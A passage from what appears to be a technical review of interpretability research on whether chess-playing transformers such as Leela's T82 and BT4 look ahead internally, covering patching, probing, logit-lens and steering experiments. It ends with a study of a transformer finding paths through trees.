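| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, then the solver moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
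| The solver captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 11233 | Weak |

The same ordering held for the third move and, less clearly, for the seventh. The attention head L12H12 followed a similar rule. In some longer puzzles, it carried information to the first move's square from the fifth move's square as well as the third's. A few groups, such as 12334 and 12344, did not fit the rule. Still, a network with a separate memorised pattern for every tactic would not necessarily treat the third and fifth moves alike, so this is some evidence that T82 reuses one mechanism at different distances.

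The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its square had a small effect, and probes predicted the move only slightly better from T82 than from a randomly initialised network. To get about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, Cruz had to relax the filter so that the weak network could give the right first move a probability of up to 20% instead of 5%. More of these puzzles may therefore be solvable without looking far ahead. A distant square can also matter because of what stands on it now, such as an undefended piece, and patching does not distinguish this from the effect of a future move to the square.

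Probes could predict the opponent's moves (the second and fourth) well, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the solver's moves. It is unclear whether the network uses this information indirectly or hardly uses it at all.

The results also depend on the kind of tactic. L12H12, the head that Jenner and colleagues identified, matters most in puzzles of type 112, especially those that end in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, seems to play a similar role in longer puzzles without a checkmate. In three-move puzzles of types 122 and 123, no single head had a strong effect. Nobody has found an equally clear mechanism for the tactics where L12H12 matters less.

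### Two lines at once

A commenter on Jenner's post suggested that a network able to follow one line of play should be able to follow several in parallel, since networks tend to have computation to spare. Cruz tested this on puzzles with two plausible first moves, A and B. T82 had to give each move a probability of at least 30% and be confident about how play would continue after either one. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares, and the correct line could not end in checkmate. Of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions.

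Patching the square of first move B made T82 more likely to choose A, and vice versa, as expected. Patching the square of B's third move often had the same effect, so T82 represents something about how both lines continue, and both continuations affect its choice. The four groups Cruz shows were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each, and T82 clearly preferred one of the two moves in at least half of the puzzles.

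This doesn't establish internal search. Probabilities have to add up to one, so lowering B's score makes A more likely even if the network computes the two scores separately. L12H12 does appear to treat the lines separately, carrying information from each line's third move to its own first move. The lines might affect each other only at the end, when the network converts its scores into probabilities. That would still be a simple comparison if each score reflected an evaluation of where its line leads, but the experiment can't show whether it does. Cruz accepts that these methods cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. They do show that T82 can represent at least two continuations in the same pass.

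There is related evidence from BT4, a later and larger Leela transformer with 1,024 numbers for each square. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues broke its computation into small parts. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained replacements that approximate each layer's output with a large dictionary of features. For the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each square on its own, the replacement computes

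z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

where x is the input, ŷ approximates the layer's output, and TopK keeps only the 30 largest of 16,384 feature activations and sets the rest to zero. A similar replacement handles attention. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here" or "our pawn can capture this piece".

To find out which features support a move, Lin and colleagues removed the active features one at a time and recorded how much the move's probability changed. They compared the 100 most influential features for BT4's top two moves. On average, the two moves shared 7% of the features in the combined set. The overlap was 1.6% when BT4 strongly favored one move and 8.4% when it had no clear favorite. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than features for the other move.

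The researchers call this parallel reasoning. BT4 does process its candidate moves in parallel, but like T82, it scores each move from the vectors of its source and target squares. Moves between different squares would therefore tend to depend on different features even if the network never looked past the current position. Two moves by the same piece, which share a source square, had a higher overlap of 13.7%. Separate pathways are compatible with search, but they are evidence of it only if each one contains a line of future moves.

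### A test against search

The commenter p.b., who had argued that Leela might only recognise multi-move patterns, published a test of this idea in September 2024, titled *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The test uses Leela's value output, which estimates the probability of winning. If the network chooses the first move of a forced checkmate because it has worked out the checkmate, this estimate should be high, whereas it could stay low if the network has only recognised a promising kind of move.

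p.b. collected 193,704 chess problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. Composers design such problems to be hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in real games, so a network that relies on familiar patterns should struggle to understand them. p.b. removed problems with invented rules, checked the solutions with Stockfish and kept the 1,895 that had exactly one winning move.

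Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half of the checkmate problems. It did better on longer checkmates than on shorter ones, although longer ones are normally harder for people and search programs. Its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% in the problems it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to roughly zero even when Leela picked the winning move.

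p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't be responsible for a substantial part of Leela's strength, while conceding that the results also fit a mixture in which pattern recognition does most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps.

A researcher from the original look-ahead study replied that the problems were probably too hard. Leela might often have picked the right first move by luck, because it looked natural, without working out why it won. The original study had used its weak-network filter to avoid these cases. p.b. had considered the same filter but expected critics to object that it selects exactly the puzzles that such networks are bad at.

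The two agreed more than their titles suggest. The researcher thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. They disagreed mainly about whether there is a point at which pattern recognition turns into search. p.b. thought there must be a point where a network can discard much of its stored knowledge because a general procedure has made it unnecessary, but that Leela had not reached it. The researcher saw no such point between a lookup table and brute-force search. p.b. also proposed retraining Leela on helpmates, chess problems where both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead procedure should transfer to these much better than a collection of ordinary attacking patterns, though p.b. expected the result to be hard to interpret. The researcher expected Leela to learn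 helpmates faster than a network trained from scratch, but mostly because of something closer to pattern recognition than to search.

Later findings weaken p.b.'s inference from the value output. For a player who chooses moves with probabilities π, the value of a position is the average value of the positions that follow:

V(s) = Σ π(m | s) · V(s, m)

Here V(s, m) is the probability of winning after move m. Sandmann and colleagues checked T82's win estimates against this rule on two large sets of puzzles, and they matched to within about eight percentage points. Suppose Leela gives the winning move a probability of 40% and every other move loses. Under the rule, Leela's win estimate is then 40%, even if it evaluates the winning move perfectly. A moderate estimate is therefore weak evidence that the network missed the win. T82's average estimate was 63% on the puzzles that it solved and that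 passed the weak-network filter, though the selection also required T82 to favour the winning move.

The finding about longer checkmates doesn't carry over to puzzles from real games either. Lin and colleagues tested BT4, without search, on Lichess checkmate puzzles:

| Moves by the solver until checkmate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

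This is the decline p.b. expected from a network that looks ahead. But longer checkmates probably also involve more complicated patterns, which could explain the decline without look-ahead. The table is therefore only weak evidence of look-ahead, though it does remove an argument against it.

### Reading out a move at every layer

Sandmann and colleagues asked instead whether T82 plays the right move when it has worked it out. To see how the network ranks moves partway through its computation, they adapted the logit lens, a method from language model research that feeds a middle layer's activations straight into the output stage, skipping the remaining layers. T82 rescales its activations in every layer, so the researchers kept the later layers' rescaling and set their other contributions to zero. They did not train a separate decoder for each layer, because researchers usually train such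 decoders to reproduce the final answer, and that would have hidden the differences between the middle layers and the final answer that they were looking for.

Each of the layers, numbered 0 to 14, then has a policy that can play chess. The researchers held a tournament between these policies.

| Policy read out after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
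| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Most of the improvement comes in the early and late layers. The middle layers spread their probability over the moves about as widely as the final layer does, but their ranking of the moves hardly resembles the final one until around layer 12. T82's top move can change from layer to layer. In one puzzle, the winning knight sacrifice was the top move at layer 6, but it was overtaken by a bad queen check in layers 9 and 10 and again by a rook move at layer 12. The final layer gave the sacrifice a probability of 87.5%.

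In many other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the winning move ranks first at some layer but not at the end of the network. Using filters like those of the original look-ahead study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that T82 solved. In every forgotten puzzle, after the correct first move is played for it, T82 gives each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50%. Forgotten puzzles also appeared in several other Leela networks.

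In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, and only the final feed-forward step displaced it. With so many layers, some will rank the right move first by chance, but a chance result in an early layer does not easily explain these cases.

### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three original look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. A probe predicted that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Removing the single attention weight in L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In one forgotten mate-in-two puzzle, this cut the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

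The researchers counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's square lowered the log odds by a larger amount than 95% of the same patches on random squares did. Of the forgotten puzzles they could use for patching, 85.9% met this criterion.

Look-ahead can be present without producing the answer, so they also measured how often the right move depends on it. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first at layer 13, the second-to-last layer. They then set attention weights to zero and checked whether the move still ranked first.

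| Attention weights cut | Right move loses first place at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

L13H3 is one of the additional heads Cruz had identified, and it seems to serve partly as a backup. The percentages are lower bounds, since information about later moves can take other paths. Even so, T82 still found the right move after both cuts in more than half of these puzzles. It may have found some of those moves with heuristics alone. The claim that look-ahead operates normally in forgotten puzzles is well supported, but the stronger claim that it solved them is established only for a sizeable share.

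In 97% of forgotten puzzles, T82's value output rates the position after the right move above the position after the move T82 chose. This comparison requires running the network again on each new position, so it doesn't show that T82 identifies the better move when it evaluates the puzzle position itself. Its average estimate of winning is 21.6% on the puzzle position and 75.6% after the right move, so its final output does not rate the original position as won. The value and policy outputs share all 15 layers, so whatever displaces the right move in the last layer could lower both the estimate of winning and the probability given to that move.

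### A preference for safer moves

Of the puzzles with forgotten moves, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and most of the right first moves are checks or captures. In 68.3% of cases, T82 replaced the right move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, which would usually be sensible but is wrong in these positions.

They measured it with the handwritten evaluation of Stockfish 8, an old version of the engine that gives separate scores for concepts such as king safety and threats. For a concept c, a layer's preference is the change in the score that its policy would produce on average:

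Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tried to reverse this shift. For each concept and layer, they computed the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the full network's preference for the concept. They averaged it over many positions to get a single vector v and added it to the activations h of every square:

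h′ = h + α · s · v

Here s is the typical size of the layer's activations, and a negative α reduces the preference. The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, made T82 respond less to the opponent's threats. With it, T82 found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose the setting.

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%, a much larger gain than random vectors gave. T82 solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved.

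Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, which complicates the explanation. Those puzzles had no earlier solution to restore, so part of the benefit probably comes from a general push towards attacking moves, which puzzles tend to reward. The researchers examined a version of this worry, that a concept like "opponent's threats" might just be a label for captures, checks and sacrifices. Concepts that were better at picking out such moves tended to work better for steering, but three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicted.

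Steering at layer 2 gives more direct evidence of an override. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles from the general set. In these puzzles, the right move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in its log odds appeared in the final layer. If steering had helped T82 find better solutions, the improvement would probably have appeared earlier. The experiments are good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override. Steering can fix 71.7% of puzzles, but this doesn't show that the preference caused that share of the failures. How the final layer implements the override is still unknown.

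### Was the training objective at fault?

T82 was trained to match search results, so if the search itself preferred the quiet moves, T82 would only be reproducing its labels. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on each forgotten puzzle, using the settings from the run that generated T82's training data. The search typically made several hundred visits to moves from the puzzle position. On average, 93.1% of these visits went to the right move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

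Training would have used those visit shares as the label. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the policy at layer 13 was closer to that label than the final policy was, so the last layer made the network's answer worse as measured by its training loss.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that the objective favors the wrong move. But training lowers the average loss over the positions it uses, and the researchers think these positions almost certainly never came up in training. The last layer is very useful on ordinary positions, raising T82's tournament rating by about 600 points. A preference that helps in most games can persist through training even if it makes the network miss some rare sacrifices. The objective would correct each mistake that appeared in the data, but there is no guarantee that enough of them appear.

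When Leela plays as a full engine, search usually finds the forgotten moves given enough simulations, because the value output rates the position as winning one move later. But search needs more simulations than it would with move probabilities from layer 13. On puzzles that T82 already solves, search is faster with the final layer's probabilities than with layer 13's.

### A missed checkmate in BT4

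Lin and colleagues found a failure in BT4 that looks similar at first. White's queen on h3 can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7, with support from a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move only 28.8%. It prefers a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%, and gives another queen capture 26.1%.

BT4 represents the facts that make the checkmate work. Three attention features carry information about the bishop to the h7 square. Blocking that connection lowered the checkmate's probability to 23.4%, and subtracting the features at double strength lowered it to 0.7%. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied its activation onto h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3%.

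White's own pawn on g2 causes the failure, even though it has nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing the feature that detects this pawn raised the checkmate's probability to 90.6%, almost the same as taking the pawn off the board. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's defences look stable, so BT4 gives too much weight to defence and becomes less sensitive to an immediate win.

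Their tests show that the pawn feature clearly matters, but that the proposed steps between the pawn and the decision have small effects. Suppressing a feature that reflects whether White's queen is protected raised the checkmate's probability by 3.6 percentage points, out of a total change of about 62. Making g7 look exposed to a rook lowered the probability of the pawn capture by about 3 points. BT4's preferred move was also a capture that gives check, so it isn't the kind of quiet alternative that T82 usually chooses in forgotten puzzles. The case is a good example of an irrelevant detail changing the output, but it is weaker evidence of a preference for safety.

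Another of their examples is a puzzle with the same combination as the main example in Jenner and colleagues' earlier work on look-ahead, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook checkmate on h4. Features for a rook attack were active at h4, and a later attention feature carried this information to g6. They thus found much the same flow of information as Jenner and colleagues, using a different method and a larger network, but only in one position.

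### How much look-ahead decides

Across these studies, the evidence for look-ahead is by far the strongest for the third move. The fifth move matters in some kinds of puzzle, and the seventh is near the limit of what anyone has detected. T82 can represent two continuations at once, but nobody has shown that it evaluates both and picks the better one. Look-ahead can change the move T82 favours, but later layers can still override that move because of factors that have little to do with the line of play.

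It is unknown how often look-ahead decides Leela's move in an ordinary game, because all the measurements of its effect come from tactical puzzles, most of which researchers selected to make look-ahead likely. Researchers could get a first estimate by cutting the look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 on random positions from real games and counting how often the chosen move changes.

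## A chess transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

T82 learned from the results of Leela's kind of tree search, while the transformers in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) learned from the evaluations of Stockfish 16. The paper tested how closely a network could match a search-based engine without running a search itself. The largest network has 270 million parameters and reached a grandmaster-level rating in online blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Almost everything researchers know about this network comes from watching it play, so its strength alone may not show that it plans internally.

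### Labels from 10 million games

Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. Stockfish then evaluated each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, producing 15.3 billion evaluations, or action values. This would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing. The researchers published the dataset as ChessBench.

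Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted each score c into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · c))

A one-pawn advantage corresponds to a win percentage of 59%, and a three-pawn advantage to 75%. The network was trained to predict which of 128 equal bins between 0% and 100% contained the win percentage, much as a language model predicts the next token.

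The network receives a position as a string of 77 characters, with one for each square and the rest for details such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. Unlike T82, it doesn't receive earlier positions.

### Three targets and the meaning of "without search"

Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets, each of which leads to a different way of choosing a move.

| Target | Input | Prediction | How the player chooses |
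|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | A position and one legal move | Win percentage after that move | Evaluates every legal move and takes the highest |
| State value | A position | Win percentage for the side to move | Evaluates the position after every legal move and takes the worst one for the opponent |
| Best move (behavioural cloning) | A position | Stockfish's preferred move | Takes the legal move with the highest probability |

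The action-value network gives a probability P(z | s, a) to each bin z, so its estimate for move a in position s is the average

Q(s, a) = Σ P(z | s, a) · z

A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the action-value network runs about 30 times per move. The state-value network does too, and it also needs a program that implements the rules of chess to set up the position after each legal move. Ruoss and colleagues accept that using the state-value network this way may count as a one-step search, and they claim play "without search" only for the action-value and behavioural cloning networks.

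But the action-value player also relies on ordinary code to list the legal moves and compare their values, so "without search" means that no program builds a tree deeper than the immediate choice. Only the network itself could take the opponent's reply into account. Of the three networks, only the behavioural cloning network is a policy network like T82's, and the main results come from action-value networks.

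### How well it plays

The largest network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people. In 228 other games, nearly all against bots, it was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions, while many bots play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. People and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also be better at punishing the network's tactical mistakes.

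Strong human players who reviewed the games found that the network played aggressively and often sacrificed pieces. They could explain most of its losses to bots by a single blunder in each game. In one game, the network captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White then moved a pawn from g3 to g4, which opened the white queen's path to the bishop and cut off the bishop's retreat. Reliably looking even a few moves ahead would have prevented this blunder.

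Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling networks of this kind "grandmaster". The label is based on results in online blitz and engine tournaments, and nobody has tested the networks at the slow time controls of serious tournament chess.

The table shows results from a tournament between programs and from 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counts as solved only if the player finds the whole sequence of moves.

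| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
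| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading this as a comparison between supervised training and the reward training AlphaZero received through self-play, because the players differ in too many other ways. AlphaZero and Leela use the history of the game, and some of the players search. AlphaZero's network had about 28 million parameters and learned from 44 million games, while the largest transformer had ten times as many parameters and learned from 10 million games. Ruoss and colleagues therefore think some conclusions are safe only within their own family of networks, where they could keep everything else fixed.

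Another reason for caution is that Ruoss and colleagues may have mislabeled Leela's network. They list it as trained by reinforcement learning and describe it as convolutional, but its name and dimensions match T82, the supervised transformer that Jenner and colleagues studied. If it is the same network, one of the two apparently reward-trained networks in the table was supervised.

It is fairer to compare players that choose moves in the same way. When Leela uses its value output to evaluate the position after every legal move, it is 119 points stronger than the 270-million-parameter transformer, which also evaluates every move. Leela's policy output needs only one pass and is about as strong as that transformer.

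### Targets, labels and depth

The researchers compared the three targets by training a network with 9 million parameters on each, using positions from 1 million games. The action-value network solved 83.3% of the puzzles, the state-value network 77.5% and the behavioural cloning network 65.7%.

The three networks learned from the same games, but the action-value network had more training data because each position supplies about 30 action values and only one state value and one best move. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 40 million examples for each target and had the resulting players compete. The table gives their ratings relative to behavioural cloning.

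| Target | Same games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Action value | +492 | +252 |
| State value | +257 | +264 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0 | 0 |

With equal data, action values lost their advantage over state values, but behavioural cloning remained about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect the cloning labels contain too little information. The best move alone doesn't show whether the next-best move was nearly as good or lost the game. They expect training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap.

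But the behavioural cloning network also chooses its move in a single pass, while the others evaluate each possible move separately. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the labels and how much from this extra computation.

Labels from a longer search made little difference. Puzzle accuracy was 84.0% when Stockfish spent 0.05 seconds on each evaluation and 83.3% when it spent 0.5 seconds. The small network was probably limited by its own size or training, not by the length of Stockfish's search.

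Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers, making the deeper networks narrower to keep the number of parameters constant. A transformer might spread the steps of a search over its layers, in which case a deeper network could look further ahead. Puzzle accuracy rose from 62.3% with 2 layers to 76.2% with 4 and 81.3% with 8, then leveled off, at 80.4% with 16.

A commenter on Jenner's post about T82 saw this as consistent with shallow look-ahead, and suspected that longer look-ahead is hard to learn for a network that has no explicit search to build on and whose layers share no weights. Such a network would have to learn each step of a search separately, whereas the recurrent Sokoban agent can reuse the same weights at every tick.

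This reading fits the evidence from T82, where look-ahead is clear for the third move and barely detectable for the seventh. But accuracy could also level off in a network without any look-ahead, because extra layers also help a network represent the current position, and that benefit has limits too. The 16-layer network's narrower layers may also have offset some of the benefit of its depth. Sorting the puzzles by solution length would help, because if the extra layers look further ahead, they should improve accuracy most on puzzles with the longest solutions.

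### Failing to finish a won game

In a game against a human, the 9-million-parameter network could have forced checkmate in three moves by giving check with a knight on h6. It gave check on d6 instead, which forced checkmate in five.

The training labels explain this choice. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score, and the researchers labelled every such position as a 100% chance of winning. Both checks therefore belonged in the top bin, along with any advantage of more than about 13 pawns, so nothing in the training favoured the faster checkmate.

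A forced checkmate in five wins if the player follows it through, and after the first move and the reply, it is four moves away. But the network doesn't remember what it chose, and at the next turn another move may also force checkmate in five. That move has the same label as the one that forces checkmate in four, so the network might switch to it and be no closer to winning. Each extra move adds a risk of a serious mistake, and even a 1% risk per move adds up to almost 10% over ten extra moves.

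To avoid this on Lichess, the researchers used Stockfish. If the network and Stockfish both rated the network's top five moves above 99%, the player made the one Stockfish rated highest, so a search program helped finish some of the games behind the Lichess ratings. The researchers added another rule for draws by repetition, which the network cannot detect because it isn't given the game's history.

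The missed checkmate in three is poor evidence against look-ahead, because a network could work out both checkmates completely and still rate them equally, matching its labels. Unlike the Sokoban agent, this network had no penalty for each step to favour finishing quickly, and no memory to carry a plan from one move to the next.

### From strength to look-ahead

Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain the network's play. Almost every new game contains many positions that are not in the training data, and only 1.33% of the puzzles start from a position in that data. They conclude that the transformer has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm.

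The evidence shows only that the transformer approximates the results of Stockfish's algorithm, which heuristics could also do in new positions. Stockfish uses a fast neural network to judge the positions its search reaches, so part of what the transformer has to reproduce isn't search.

Jenner and colleagues describe the transformer as playing without any *external* search, and their emphasis leaves open the possibility that it looks ahead internally. This is plausible because T82, which has about the same number of layers and also learned from the results of a search, does look ahead. But two networks can play equally well for different reasons, so the evidence from inside T82 cannot replace a test of this transformer.

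Some of the transformer's games suggest that any look-ahead it has is unreliable. In one, it favoured a rook capture and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish rated the opponent's as better. One move later, the network's evaluation agreed with Stockfish's. Looking one step further ahead might have corrected the evaluation before the capture. Like the lost bishop, this is only an anecdote, and the reviewers picked it because it was striking.

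The researchers also tested the 9-million-parameter network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns. The network's Lichess rating against bots fell from 2054 to 1539. The pieces move as usual in Chess960, so a general look-ahead procedure should still work. The large drop therefore suggests that the network relies heavily on familiar positions. However, a planner could also play worse if it misjudged the unfamiliar positions at the end of each line.

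### Unfamiliar positions

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) examined unfamiliar positions in more detail. They trained a new 270-million-parameter network on the best moves in ChessBench, so it is a behavioural clone, unlike the action-value network. They removed all training positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or those where one player has two bishops on the same colour of square. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones, without blocking illegal moves.

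| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial positions with 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network learned rules that apply beyond its training positions. In the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves were attempts to move a pinned piece, which would have exposed its own king. It did this in only four of the 342 cases with a pinned piece on the board.

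The quality of the moves is harder to judge from the table, because a good move may differ from Stockfish's. Several moves may be equally good at the start of a game, and a side with 15 knights may have many ways to win.

Full games are more informative. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third out of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. It came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, against a version of Stockfish adapted to such variants. On Lichess, however, its ratings were almost the same in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Chess960 handicaps people too, because they also rely on patterns and memorised openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

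These results are consistent with a network that has learned how the pieces move but whose evaluations depend on how familiar the position is. They may not apply to the original network, which plays far better. The new network solved only 58.8% of ordinary puzzles from start to finish, while a behavioural clone trained by Ruoss and colleagues, with one-thirtieth of the parameters, solved 65.7% of a different set.

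### Inside the network

At least two studies have examined the internals of the original 270-million-parameter network, but neither tested it for look-ahead.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, trained probes to detect six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts. Probe accuracy reached about 85% in early layers but typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15. Probes trained on standard chess also did worse on Chess960. For knight outposts, the accuracy of one kind of probe dropped from 83.6% to 72.4%.

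Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations and that the network relies on memorised patterns. The probes don't establish either claim. A late layer may drop a concept that earlier layers have already used to evaluate a move, and a probe can transfer badly to new positions even when the network handles them well. The Chess960 test also used only 40 positions per concept.

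*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes a more direct test of what the network uses. A linear probe identified pinned pieces much better than several baselines. Shifting the activations along the corresponding direction often changed the predicted value of a move, but rarely changed which move the network recommended. A control direction for a broader concept, a king standing in line with a rook, bishop or queen, had an even larger effect on the value, so the effect was not specific to pins.

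The recommended move rarely changed, possibly because the player compares about 30 separate evaluations, and an intervention that lowers all of them equally leaves the choice unchanged. A test for look-ahead would need to account for this, but researchers could probably adapt the patching experiment from T82, because this network also has a separate token for each square. They could disturb the square where the third move of a winning line lands, then check whether the value of the first move falls by more than the values of the alternatives. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

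### Stronger networks since

Later networks play better without search and need much less computation. Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF, a transformer with 191 million parameters, on Leela's self-play games. They rated it on a scale that sets the network of Ruoss and colleagues at 2299. Leela-CF reached 2374 with a single pass per move, using about one fifty-sixth of that network's computation. It reached 2466 when its value output evaluated every legal move. An earlier network by Monroe and Chalmers had reached 2347 with a single pass and 2385 when evaluating every legal move.

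Monroe and colleagues attribute part of the gain to an attention mechanism that adapts to the geometry of the board. In small networks with otherwise the same training, it added 83 rating points over a standard way of encoding positions. Nobody has shown that these points come from looking further ahead, and a better representation of the current position could explain them.

Small differences in such ratings don't mean much, because the ratings depend on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the networks of Ruoss and colleagues against Stockfish and gives the 136-million-parameter network 2584 and the 270-million-parameter one 2505, which reverses the order of the two largest.

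When Miłosz and colleagues used rewards to train BT4, their highest-rated version gained only about 17 rating points. Most of the puzzles it newly solved were ones where the original BT4 had ranked the right move second or third. It solved none of the puzzles where the original had given the solution a probability below about 5%.

A copy of BT4 trained only on puzzles gained about three percentage points in puzzle accuracy, reaching 96.8%, but lost about 258 points in playing strength. Puzzle accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a network plays whole games.

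## Search and planning in other supervised networks

The chess networks learned from the results of engines' searches. Supervised labels can also contain much less planning, such as only the solution to a puzzle, or much more, such as a written record of each step in a search. A network trained only on answers must find its own way to produce them, while one trained on written searches can learn to write the next step and read the earlier ones from the text.

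| Task | What the label contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Path through a tree | The nodes from start to goal | How to choose between branches |
| Maze | The squares on the shortest path | How to find the path |
| Chess puzzle | The best first move | The later moves that justify it |
| Graph search or Sudoku, with written steps | Each step of a search program, including wrong turns | Very little |
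| Ordinary text | The next word | Any plan the writer had |

### Finding a path through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a small transformer on trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's edges, followed by a goal node and the root (the top node). The training label is the path from the root to the goal, which the network has to write one node at a time. The network has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

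At each branch, the network must work out which child leads to the goal without writing any intermediate steps. For example, a smaller tree could have the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→6, 3→7, 6→8 and 6→9. If the root is 1 and the goal is 9, the network must first choose between 2 and 3.

1. Layer 1 joins the two ends of each edge, so that the token for 9 also carries the information that its parent is 6. It also copies the goal, 9, to the final position in the input, where the network produces its next output.
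2. Layer 2 looks for the edge that ends at 9 and copies its parent, 6, to the final position.
3. Layer 3 looks for the edge that ends at 6 and adds 3.
4. Layer 4 looks for the edge that ends at 3 and reaches 1, where the path currently stands. The next step is therefore 3.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. The network climbs from the goal to the root even though the labels list the path from the root down, so it did not copy its procedure from the labels. Climbing is much easier because every node has only one parent, while a search from the root may have to try several branches. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical follow-up, analyses a one-layer transformer that does the same kind of task and writes out its steps. That network first writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses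 it.

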